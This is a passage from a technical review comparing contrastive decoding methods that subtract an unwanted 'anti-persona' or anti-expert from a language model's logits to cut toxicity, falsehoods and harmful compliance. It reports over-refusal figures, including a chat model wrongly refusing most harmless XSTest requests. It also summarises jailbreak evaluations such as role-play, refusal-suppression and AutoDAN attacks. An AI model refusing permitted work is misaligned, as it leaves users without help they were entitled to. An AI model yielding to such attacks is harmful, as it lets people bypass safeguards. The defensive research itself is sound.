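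However, a mismatch in size does not always weaken the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a 7-billion-parameter model trained to state falsehoods from Llama 2 chat models of three sizes, without a matched expert. The share of TruthfulQA questions on which the best answer outranked every false one rose by 8.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, 9.7 for the 13-billion and 13.3 for the 70-billion. The leftover term may help on factual questions, since larger models tend to know more, but subtracting the ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model from the 70-billion one lowered the same score from 37.7 to 33.7. Pairing DetoxiGen's small detoxifier with a small expert would be the deciding test.

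### Two opposing soft prompts

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, train a wanted character as well as an unwanted one. They start with the standard safe system prompt for Llama 2 and a reversed version that describes a "helpless, threatful and harmful assistant" that follows every instruction. They convert both prompts into vectors and then adjust these by training.

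ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions for the training data. A version of Llama 2 without safety training answered each one under the safe prompt, the reversed prompt and no prompt, giving 600 instruction-answer pairs. ChatGPT then labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance. Training makes refusals of harmful requests more likely and compliance less likely under the safeguarding prompt, and does the opposite under the adversarial prompt. On harmless requests, training pushes both prompts toward the same ordinary answers, so the subtraction should change little there. The two prompts therefore make one model work much like a matched expert and anti-expert.

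Like ROSE on open questions, the method subtracts half the adversarial logits from the safeguarding logits (α = 1) and picks the highest-scoring token. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests from each of five collections. The table shows the share of responses that ChatGPT judged harmless. For the middle columns, they subtracted the logits the model gives with no system prompt, or with the hand-written reversed prompt.

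| Model | Safe prompt only | Minus no prompt | Minus written prompt | Two trained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
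| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

The trained prompts beat the hand-written ones by eight points on average, and almost all of the gain came from models with weak safety training. The hand-written villain prompt did no better than having no system prompt, which is some evidence against the idea that a description captures the unwanted character.

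The safeguarding prompt contributed more than the prompt for the unwanted character. Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained prompts with written ones on the two uncensored Llama models. The following shares of harmless responses are averages over three of the collections.

| Wanted prompt | Subtracted prompt | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Written | 82% | 86% |
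| Written | Trained | 84% | 90% |
| Trained | Written | 88% | 98% |
| Trained | Trained | 95% | 99% |
| None | Trained | 17% | 17% |

Training only the subtracted prompt added two and four points, while training only the wanted prompt added six and twelve. Subtracting the trained unwanted character without using a wanted prompt left five out of six responses harmful. An uncensored model already tends to comply with harmful requests, so its predictions probably resemble the unwanted character's, leaving little to subtract. DExperts had the same difficulty when it used an anti-expert alone to steer hostile prompts toward positive text.

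The two trained prompts also helped against jailbreaks. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmless responses rose from 21% to 75% under a role-play attack and from 44% to 96% under an attack that forbids the usual refusal phrases. Zhao and colleagues point out that the adversarial prompt is a kind of jailbreak made of vectors.

They checked usefulness on three of the seven models by having ChatGPT compare each model's answers to 100 everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The win rate stayed at 83% for the Llama 2 model, rose from 88% to 89% for the Llama 3 model and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco-7B. Truthfulness changed by at most two points. The losses look small, but a drop of a few points could easily go undetected in a sample of 100.

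### Adapters as anti-experts

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, can store more than a soft prompt can and leaves the original weights untouched. It adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and training changes only these thin matrices. A program can switch the corrections on to get the unwanted character's logits and off to get the base model's.

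Zhang and colleagues compared an adapter trained on 10,000 false answers with a prompt telling Llama-2-7B-chat to make things up. On TruthfulQA, the chat model ranked the best answer first on 37.6% of questions by itself, 37.9% with the prompted version subtracted and 46.3% with the trained one subtracted. This strongly favors training, though they report only one misleading prompt. Guo and colleagues reported a much lower 40.5% for the same trained method, although the other two TruthfulQA scores nearly match. An adapter trained on 1,000 false answers reached only 39.1%, so the amount of data also mattered.

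The gains were smaller in free text. In biographies written by Llama-2-7B-chat, the share of correct facts rose from 63.8% to 66.3% with Zhang and colleagues' method and to 68.1% with Guo and colleagues' DHI. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that in models that answer questions about images, the improvement in free text came entirely from truncation, which pushes the model towards always choosing its most likely token. Truncation is less likely to explain the gains in the biographies, because the unsteered model already chose its most likely token every time.

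An adapter saves memory only if it is attached to the model it steers. Guo and colleagues' adapter is attached to the untuned Llama-2-7B but steers the chat version, so the program has to load both models.

Subtracting an unwanted character that closely resembles the base model can also make good responses worse. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined training with prompting by giving an uncensored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an unsafe system prompt and subtracting a multiple of its logits from the original's. As the multiple rose from 0 to 1, harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score on responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. At a multiple of 1, as with ROSE at c = 1, the preferences that both sets of logits share cancel out, including those for ordinary good English. The expert-free formula avoids this by giving the base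 logits extra weight.

Hu and colleagues got much better results by subtracting only when a separate safety model flagged the latest 40 tokens. The program then deleted those tokens and wrote them again. Harmful responses fell to 4.57%, with a quality score of 49.6. Asking the model to criticise its own deleted text, instead of subtracting, gave about the same rate of harmful responses (4.53%) and a higher quality score (56.0).

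Some newer methods change how the model computes instead of adding a prompt or an adapter. *HICD* (2025) spreads out the model's attention so that the model makes more factual errors, then uses the expert-free formula to subtract the result. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) runs a small network beside the frozen model. This network reads the model's hidden states and produces its own logits, so the large model runs only once per token. A LoRA adapter changes those hidden states, so it needs a second full run.

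Krishna and colleagues trained their side network as an expert that gives safe answers, and they mix the two sets of logits as λz + (1 − λ)z_side, with λ between 0 and 1. When a classifier switched the network on only for unsafe requests, the score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, improved by 93%, and the model kept 98% of its score on ordinary conversation. The side network could instead be trained on toxic text as an anti-expert. Setting λ to 1 + α would then give (1 + α)z − αz_side, which is the expert-free formula.

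## Which approach suppresses more, and what it does to fluency

Raising the contrast strength can make almost any of these methods suppress more toxicity, but it usually makes the text worse. Toxicity scores are therefore hard to compare unless the methods produce about equally fluent text. Results are most informative when one method is both less toxic and more fluent than another. When one is less toxic and the other more fluent, a different contrast strength might have reversed the order.

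The main toxicity tests don't directly compare a prompted anti-persona with a trained anti-expert. Each compares one of the two with something else, such as a discriminator, so judging them against each other means using several experiments with different prompts and scoring.

### Anti-experts against a discriminator

Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with several other methods on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They tested PPLM on only 1,000 because it was so slow. Every method sampled from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Values in the last column are lower when the text is repetitive.

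| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on clean web pages | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert, Small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
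| Expert and anti-expert, Medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| Expert and anti-expert, Large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The pair of Large models was less toxic than GeDi and far more fluent. The anti-expert alone also beat GeDi on both measures, but by smaller margins, and its continuations were more repetitive. The model given further training was about as fluent as the pair but much more toxic.

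Liu and colleagues chose the strength for DExperts after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, but ran GeDi with its recommended settings. At a lower strength, GeDi would probably have been more fluent but also more toxic. It was already more toxic than DExperts, so the ranking should hold.

The improvement looks larger in the automatic scores than it would to a reader. The unsteered model's toxicity probability of 52% is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, the unsteered model would produce a toxic one about 2.9% of the time, and the Large pair about 0.5%. When crowdworkers compared random continuations of 120 prompts, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. They also rated the two equally fluent, which suggests that a rise in perplexity from 25 to 32 is hard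 to notice.

### A prompt against a classifier

Pei and colleagues compared PREADD with FUDGE on OPT-6.7B, using 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and the 1,000 most toxic ones. They averaged toxicity over all continuations instead of taking the most toxic of 25, and measured perplexity with the largest GPT-3 model.

| | Toxicity, random prompts | Perplexity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
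|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unsteered | 0.152 | 49.9 | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.355 | 26.6 |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.299 | 69.1 |

On random prompts, the small difference between PREADD and FUDGE could easily be chance (p = 0.38). On toxic prompts, PREADD lowered toxicity by 20% and FUDGE by only 5%, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. PREADD also did better on GPT-J-6B, where toxicity fell from 0.301 to 0.269 with PREADD and to 0.293 with FUDGE. FUDGE did worse even though its classifier was trained on scores from Perspective API, which was also used to measure toxicity in the evaluation.

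The classifier may have worked poorly because the prompts were already abusive. If it rates nearly every continuation of an insult as toxic, its scores barely differ between candidate words. PREADD compares two sets of predictions that follow the same insult, so the insult has less influence on the difference.

FUDGE was the only method restricted to sampling from the 100 most likely tokens, so its low perplexity is not evidence of better writing. Pei and colleagues did not report results for an unsteered model with the same restriction, which would have shown how much of FUDGE's fluency, and perhaps of its reduction in toxicity, came from the restriction.

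PREADD probably reduces fluency somewhat. Human raters judged 400 continuations of toxic prompts from the unsteered model and 400 from PREADD. The share they called toxic fell from 56% to 44% with PREADD, and the share they called fluent fell from 61.5% to 56.5%. The drop in fluency could be chance (p = 0.14), but in an earlier trial with 100 direct comparisons, raters also found the unsteered text more fluent in 41% of cases and PREADD's in 32%.

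### How subtraction can ruin good text

Subtraction harms fluency mostly through words that neither the base model nor the unwanted character would normally use. In the earlier three-token example, suppose a fourth, nonsensical token has a base logit of −4 and an unwanted logit of −9. The base model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The expert-free formula at α = 1 gives it a steered logit of 2 × (−4) − (−9) = 1, the same as "walked", which raises its probability to about 10%.

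| | "thanked" | "insulted" | "walked" | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Unwanted character | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.0005% |
| Subtraction, α = 1 | 71% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 87% |
| Truncation, then subtraction, α = 1 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Union operator, α = 24 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 0.2% |

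The unwanted character makes the nonsense about 200 times less likely than the base model does, and the formula increases a token's score with that ratio, however small the two probabilities are. At α = 2 the formula squares the ratio, which makes the nonsense the most likely choice. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and models estimate their probabilities poorly, so some will have a large ratio by chance.

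Truncation solves this by removing nonsense tokens before the subtraction. "Thanked" and "insulted" together cover 84% of the base probability, so a rule that keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 90% also keeps "walked" and stops there. But truncation doesn't protect "walked" from the subtraction.

A one-sided penalty, such as self-debiasing, never rewards a token, so nonsensical tokens gain probability only when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A program that samples from the whole vocabulary will still occasionally pick one, as it would without steering. A developer can combine the penalty with a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens.

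Subtraction can also lower perplexity. The expert-free formula exaggerates the base model's preferences, which makes the text more predictable, while promoting stray tokens makes it less predictable. These opposing effects may be why PREADD's effect on perplexity varies so much between models. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, perplexity fell from 13.5 to 12.7 on Llama-2-13B but rose from 22.9 to 32.4 on Pythia-12B.

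### The union operator

Dekoninck and colleagues designed a one-sided penalty that allows much stronger steering. The union of two models gives each token the higher of its two log-probabilities, before rescaling. They compute

log P − 0.96 × max(log P, log P⁻)

where P⁻ comes from the same model with a prompt for toxic text, and then divide by the sum of the weights, 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the toxic prompt makes a token less likely, the maximum is log P, and the result is

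(log P − 0.96 log P) / 0.04 = log P

so the token is unchanged. If the toxic prompt makes it more likely, the result is

(log P − 0.96 log P⁻) / 0.04 = 25 log P − 24 log P⁻

which is the expert-free formula with α = 24. A token that the toxic prompt makes just 10% more likely loses nine-tenths of its probability before rescaling, and one that it makes twice as likely practically disappears. The same conversion shows that their version of PREADD, which has a weight of 0.6, uses α = 1.5.

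In the test, three models wrote replies to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's "politically incorrect" forum. Perspective scored the replies for toxicity, and the perplexity of each model's steered text was computed with the same model unsteered. The table gives toxicity, then perplexity.

| | Llama-2-13B | Pythia-12B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
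| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 / 15.5 | 0.230 / 27.7 | 0.253 / 22.5 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 / 14.7 | 0.212 / 24.4 | 0.241 / 20.6 |
| PREADD, α = 1.5 | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
| Union, α = 24 | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |
| Union, α = 99 | 0.186 / 12.1 | 0.171 / 26.2 | 0.188 / 24.2 |
| Union, α = 24, with classifier | 0.172 / 11.4 | 0.148 / 23.9 | 0.174 / 20.3 |

The union operator at α = 24 was less toxic and more fluent than FUDGE on all three models. This is the best evidence that a prompted character can outperform a classifier at equal fluency, at least after hostile messages. PREADD was also less toxic than FUDGE on all three, but it was less fluent on Pythia and MPT, so the type of penalty mattered as well as the prompt.

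FUDGE's perplexity is easier to interpret here than in Pei and colleagues' test, because Dekoninck and colleagues keep every token available. They score only the likeliest tokens with the classifier and give every other token the score of the text so far. FUDGE's perplexity was then slightly higher than the unsteered model's, whereas in Pei and colleagues' test it was less than half. This supports Pei and colleagues' explanation that restricting the choice to 100 tokens produced the low figure.

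Self-debiasing ranked last, but the comparison used λ = 10, the weakest of the three settings in the method's original paper. A stronger setting might have changed its ranking.

The union operator's lead over PREADD is also less clear in direct comparisons than in toxicity scores. Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose the better of two replies for toxicity and relevance. It chose the union operator over PREADD 41% to 33% of the time on Pythia and 41% to 32% on MPT, but only 40% to 38% on Llama-2-13B, where the rest were draws. The operator's main advantage seems to be fluency.

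The last row combines the prompt with a classifier. After division by 0.04, the classifier has the same weight as in FUDGE. Toxicity fell by another 10% to 14% and perplexity rose only slightly, so the prompt and the classifier apparently catch different toxic text. A developer who already has a good classifier can use an anti-persona alongside it.

### Where extra strength stops helping

Niu and colleagues published the most detailed test of strength, which ran DetoxiGen on 1,000 prompts at nine values of α. DetoxiGen subtracts probabilities, so its α is not on the same scale as the α in methods that subtract logits. The table gives five of the nine values.

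| α | Average maximum toxicity, GPT-2 Large | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 22.5 | 0.290 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 24.7 | 0.252 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 0.258 | 26.7 | 0.241 | 22.3 |
| 7 | 0.256 | 28.2 | 0.241 | 23.1 |
| 9 | 0.258 | 29.6 | 0.233 | 23.9 |

Perplexity rose with each increase in α, while toxicity hardly changed after α = 5, so Niu and colleagues chose that value. DetoxiGen bans a token when the toxic version gives it more than 1 + 1/α times its base probability. That limit falls from 2 to 1.2 as α rises from 1 to 5, but only to 1.11 as α rises to 9, so increases beyond 5 ban few additional tokens and hardly reduce toxicity further.

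Unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.499 for toxicity, with a perplexity of about 25. At α = 1, the lowest strength, DetoxiGen achieved nearly four-fifths of the toxicity reduction it reached at α = 5, and its perplexity was lower than the unsteered model's. Some of that apparent fluency probably comes from more predictable text, but a developer who cares about quality could reasonably stop at α = 1.

For methods that subtract logits, the useful range is lower:

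- PREADD's text tends to degenerate beyond a strength of 2.5, with little or no further reduction in the unwanted trait. Pei and colleagues saw this mostly when they steered towards a trait instead of away from it.
- ROSE got worse when its weight reached 1.1, which is outside the range of the ordinary formula, since α grows without limit as the weight approaches 1.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, the published version of the work on two opposing soft prompts, varied the same kind of weight from 0 to 1. Safety first rose and then fell, and they recommend 0.4 or 0.5, which corresponds to α between about 0.7 and 1.

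Too large a weight can make a model less safe as well as less fluent. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because a large weight also suppresses good candidates, which leaves the model to choose among poor ones.

The same strength can also reduce fluency much more in one model than in another. When Lu and colleagues ran the expert-free formula with an anti-expert at α = 1.8, perplexity rose from about 17 for both unsteered models to 69 on GPT-2 XL but only 26 on OPT-6.7B. Comparing models or methods at the same α is therefore not necessarily fair.

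### An attempt to hold fluency equal

Lu and colleagues came closest to comparing how much toxicity each method removes at a given fluency. Their method, UniDetox, fine-tunes a model on text that an anti-expert helped to generate. They capped the perplexity of rival methods at 10% above UniDetox's highest value across two learning rates, then looked for the setting that produced the least toxicity under that cap.

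The prompts came from ToxiGen, and Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored 25 continuations of each. Lu and colleagues trained a separate anti-expert for each model and used it without an expert. They also tested "safety preprompts", which are instructions to avoid toxic text. These results are for the groups that appeared in the anti-expert's training data, with perplexity measured by Llama-2-7B.

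| | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, unsteered | 0.60 | 10.7 | 0.46 |
| Short safety preprompt | 0.58 | 17.1 | 0.33 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.30 | 28.7 | 0.39 |
| UniDetox | 0.33 | 7.9 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, unsteered | 0.58 | 8.6 | 0.45 |
| Short safety preprompt | 0.60 | 15.6 | 0.31 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.45 | 9.9 | 0.41 |
| UniDetox | 0.29 | 7.7 | 0.27 |

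The anti-expert reduced toxicity much more on Falcon than on Llama 2, but the perplexity caps explain much of the difference. UniDetox reached a perplexity of 31.6 on Falcon with its lower learning rate, so the anti-expert was allowed almost 35. On Llama 2 the limit was 9.9, and the chosen setting came right up to it. The anti-expert halved the toxicity probability on Falcon, where it had plenty of room under the cap, and cut it by 22% on Llama 2, where it had almost none. This is evidence that suppression and fluency are closely linked when there is no matched expert.

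On Llama 2, UniDetox removed more toxicity than the anti-expert, and its text had lower perplexity than even the unsteered model's. The lower perplexity may reflect repetition rather than better fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict and the proportion of distinct sequences fell from 0.45 to 0.27. UniDetox also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.3%, while the anti-expert reduced it to 39.7%.

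The safety preprompts barely helped, which matches earlier findings about prompts that forbid toxic text in models without instruction training. Lu and colleagues did not test an anti-persona, so we can't tell from these results whether a prompt for toxic text would have matched the trained anti-expert under the same cap.

### Chat models

Subtraction has had mixed results in getting models to refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from avoiding insults. In their 2026 study of training-free methods, Si and colleagues tested ROSE on four chat models released in 2023 and 2024. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests from HarmBench and how well it did on MMLU.

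Si and colleagues also tested ROSE's positive prompt (the standard Llama 2 system prompt) by itself, so the difference between the last two columns of each group roughly indicates what subtracting the villain prompt contributed.

| | Refusals, no prompt | Refusals, system prompt | Refusals, ROSE | MMLU, no prompt | MMLU, system prompt | MMLU, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 67.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 55.6% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
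| Llama-2-7B-chat | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 23.7% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.5% | 97.5% | 83.0% | 45.4% | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.0% | 97.5% | 70.0% | 63.8% | 55.7% | 48.8% |

All four models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than with the system prompt alone, and both Llama 3.1 models refused fewer than with no system prompt. The system prompt accounted for almost all of the accuracy loss on MMLU in the three smaller models, but the subtraction accounted for about half of it in the 70-billion-parameter model.

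Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe responses are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3. If so, the subtraction could easily backfire. Suppose a model begins with a refusal 90% of the time under the positive prompt and 99% of the time under the villain prompt, because the villain prompt looks suspicious. Since refusal is more likely under the villain prompt, the expert-free formula at α = 1 lowers its probability from 90% to 45%.

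This would also explain two results in which ROSE did better than the system prompt. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama-2-7B-chat wrongly refused 91% with the system prompt but 40% with ROSE, the same as with no prompt. Jailbreaks written by the program AutoDAN succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 71% of the time with no prompt, 52.5% with the system prompt and 21.5% with ROSE. A jailbreak makes the villain more willing to comply, so the subtraction then penalises compliance.

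Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a safe answer in unusual words counts as a failure. This weakens the refusal figures because subtraction tends to change a model's wording. ROSE did much better in its original tests, but those were mostly on models with weaker safety training, and the gains may not carry over to newer models.

Si and colleagues tested no trained anti-expert. Zhang and colleagues made the nearest comparison, between their two opposing soft prompts and SafeDecoding, which steers with a separately fine-tuned safe expert. On an uncensored Llama 2 model, the soft prompts gave harmless responses to 93% to 96% of requests in three test sets, and SafeDecoding to 69% to 80%. The gap was smaller on an uncensored Llama 3 model (98% to 100% against 84% to 97%). Zhang and colleagues think that an expert tuned from such a weakly aligned model isn't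 safe enough to provide a strong contrast. On the official Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, ordinary decoding with a safe prompt already scored 98% to 100%, so there was almost no room for improvement.

### Why the figures can't be combined

These methods can't all be put in one ranking because the experiments measure different things. Liu and colleagues had models continue harmless sentences, Dekoninck and colleagues had them answer abusive messages, and Lu and colleagues used lists of hateful statements. To compute perplexity, the experiments used GPT2-XL, GPT-3, Llama-2-7B and, in one case, whichever model was being steered.

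The number of continuations sampled also changes the scores. If each continuation has a 2.9% chance of being toxic, the probability that at least one is toxic is 52% with 25 continuations but about 8% with three. Pei and colleagues used a different measure, the average toxicity over all continuations. PREADD's 20% reduction in average toxicity and the DExperts pair's 40% reduction in average maximum toxicity therefore do not show that the trained pair is twice as strong.

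Copied results create a less obvious problem. The DetoxiGen paper reports two toxicity probabilities for unsteered GPT-2 Large: 0.520, copied from 2021 results, and 0.400, newly measured on another sample of prompts. Random variation can't account for the gap of 12 percentage points, because the standard error with 1,000 prompts is about 1.6 points. The most likely cause is that Perspective's scores changed between the two measurements. DetoxiGen's own toxicity probability is 0.115 on both samples, which is a 78% reduction from the old baseline but a 71% reduction from the new one.

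A ranking across papers would require rescoring all the text with one version of one classifier, and Perspective won't be available after 2026. Detoxify could replace it, since anyone can download it and keep using the same version, but its scores won't be comparable with the Perspective figures in the older papers.

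## What each approach costs to build and run

A written anti-persona takes almost no work to build, but the full base model has to process every token twice. An anti-expert requires data and training, but if it is much smaller than the base model, it adds less computation per token than that second pass.

### Building the unwanted character

A developer can write an anti-persona in minutes. Zhong and colleagues say that their reverse prompt took little time and needed no repeated tuning with experts, and that another chatbot could have written it.

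Training takes longer than prompting, but often not much longer. Zhao and colleagues trained their two opposing soft prompts on an A100, a data-centre GPU. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues used a Quadro 6000, a slower workstation GPU.

| | Training data | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two soft prompts, for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | 600 instruction-answer pairs | Under 3 minutes per model |
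| Anti-expert for negative film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 4,650 reviews | 3 minutes |
| Toxic anti-expert, GPT-2 Small | 159,782 comments | 18 minutes |
| Toxic anti-expert, GPT-2 Large | 159,782 comments | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| Non-toxic expert, GPT-2 Small | 1.4 million comments | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Non-toxic expert, GPT-2 Large | 1.4 million comments | 14 hours 35 minutes |

The non-toxic expert took nine times as long to train as the toxic anti-expert because it had nine times as much text (91.9 million tokens against 10.3 million). It may not have needed that much text. Liu and colleagues also trained experts and anti-experts on equal amounts of text, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts. With the smallest amount, about 650 comments and three minutes of training, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi, and training on more data reduced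 it further.

This weakens the argument that prompting saves much labour. Someone judging one comment every ten seconds would label 650 in under two hours, although finding that many toxic ones could take longer. A prompt saves more work when the unwanted trait is rare.

Soft prompts are by far the smallest trained component. GPT-2 Large represents each token as 1,280 numbers, so DetoxiGen's 100 virtual tokens add 128,000 parameters to a model of 774 million, or less than 0.02%. But training a soft prompt still takes about two-thirds as much computation as fine-tuning the same model on the same text. By the usual estimate, fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text: two to compute the prediction, two to carry the error back through the layers, and two to work out how to change the weights. Training a soft prompt avoids only the last two. Zhao and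 colleagues' training was quick mainly because they used so few examples.

Fine-tuning a large model directly takes much more hardware than fine-tuning a small one. To compare proxy-tuning with ordinary tuning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at three sizes. They used four A100s for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, but needed 256 Google TPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. A developer who steers the large model with a pair of small models needs only the four A100s for fine-tuning.

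Choosing the contrast strength also takes work, whether the unwanted character comes from a prompt or a trained model. Niu and colleagues generated 225,000 continuations for every model they tuned to compare nine values. *Detoxification for LLM* uses an adaptive strength to try to avoid this search.

When the developer changes the base model, a written prompt carries over unchanged, and so does an anti-expert if the new model has the same vocabulary. A soft prompt generally needs retraining, but the developer can reuse its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained soft prompts for two uncensored Llama models on answers from three different models, and 90% to 100% of the steered responses were harmless in every case.

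### Running times on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues used the same GPU to time each method from their toxicity test. The table shows the time per continuation of up to 20 tokens. The last column gives each method's estimated computation relative to the unsteered model, based on the number of parameters that process each token.

| | Seconds | Relative time | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.094 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
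| Expert and anti-expert, Small | 0.186 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Expert and anti-expert, Medium | 0.240 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Anti-expert alone, Large | 0.248 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Expert and anti-expert, Large | 0.334 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | not estimated |

PPLM is slow because it repeatedly computes gradients for every token. The other methods took two to four times as long as the unsteered model.

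Liu and colleagues did not time a prompted anti-persona, but their timing for the lone anti-expert is a good substitute. The anti-expert is the same size as the base model, so each token takes two passes through a GPT-2 Large, as it would with an anti-persona. An anti-persona would therefore have taken about 0.25 seconds per token, a third longer than the pair of Small models.

The two GPT-2 Small helper models added only a third to the computation but doubled the time, probably because a model's layers have to run one after another. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12, so running two Small models adds 24 steps to the original 36, even though each added step is small. Shrinking a helper model therefore saves less time than the reduction in its parameter count suggests.

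Self-debiasing needs an extra pass for each attribute, so the six-attribute test by Schick and colleagues took seven passes per token. PREADD avoids this by listing several faults in one sentence. Either way, the prompt takes up space in the model's context. Schick and colleagues limited their perplexity test to sequences of 992 tokens, below GPT-2's maximum of 1,024, to leave room for the template.

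### A worked example with 70 billion parameters

The difference grows with the size of the base model, because the anti-persona needs a second pass through that model, while the anti-expert can stay small. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Its weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter.

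| Steering method | Operations per token | Extra memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 billion | none |
| Anti-persona | 280 billion | none |
| Soft prompt of 100 virtual tokens | 280 billion | under 2 MB |
| Self-debiasing with six attributes | 980 billion | none |
| Anti-expert alone, 7 billion parameters | 154 billion | 14 GB |
| Expert and anti-expert, 7 billion parameters each | 168 billion | 28 GB |

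The anti-persona doubles the computation, and the 7-billion-parameter pair adds 20%. In general, a pair needs less computation than an anti-persona if each of its models is less than half the size of the base model.

With enough use, the trained pair saves more computation than its training required. Suppose a developer trains the 7-billion-parameter pair on all the DExperts comments, about 102 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 4.3 × 10^18 operations. The pair then saves 112 billion operations per token compared with the anti-persona, so it offsets its training after about 38 million tokens, or 77,000 replies of 500 tokens each. A busy chatbot would soon produce that many replies, though a research project might never do so.

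Measured slowdowns are larger than this estimate. When Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter pair, the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as a directly tuned one, compared with the 1.2 expected from the operation count. The 13-billion-parameter model took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long, compared with an expected 2.1. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time was about as fast as a single tuned model, but it used three GPUs instead of one.

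A small helper model also has to steer well enough to be worth using. Niu and colleagues steered Llama-2-70B with a soft prompt run on either the same model or the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Detoxifier for Llama-2-70B | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.276 | 22.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.295 | 0.157 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.277 | 0.157 | 26.6 |

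The small detoxifier needed a tenth of the added computation and achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in average maximum toxicity. The toxicity probability was the same with either, but the small detoxifier reduced fluency more. This trade-off suits a developer with limited computing power, and a matched expert of the same small size might improve it.

### Batching and memory

The anti-persona often slows generation less than its operation count would suggest. To generate a token, a GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves only one conversation, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. A program can put the ordinary prompt and the anti-persona in one batch, so that the GPU reads the 140 GB of weights once for both. The second pass then takes little extra time. The 7-billion-parameter pair has separate weights, so the GPU must read another 28 GB.

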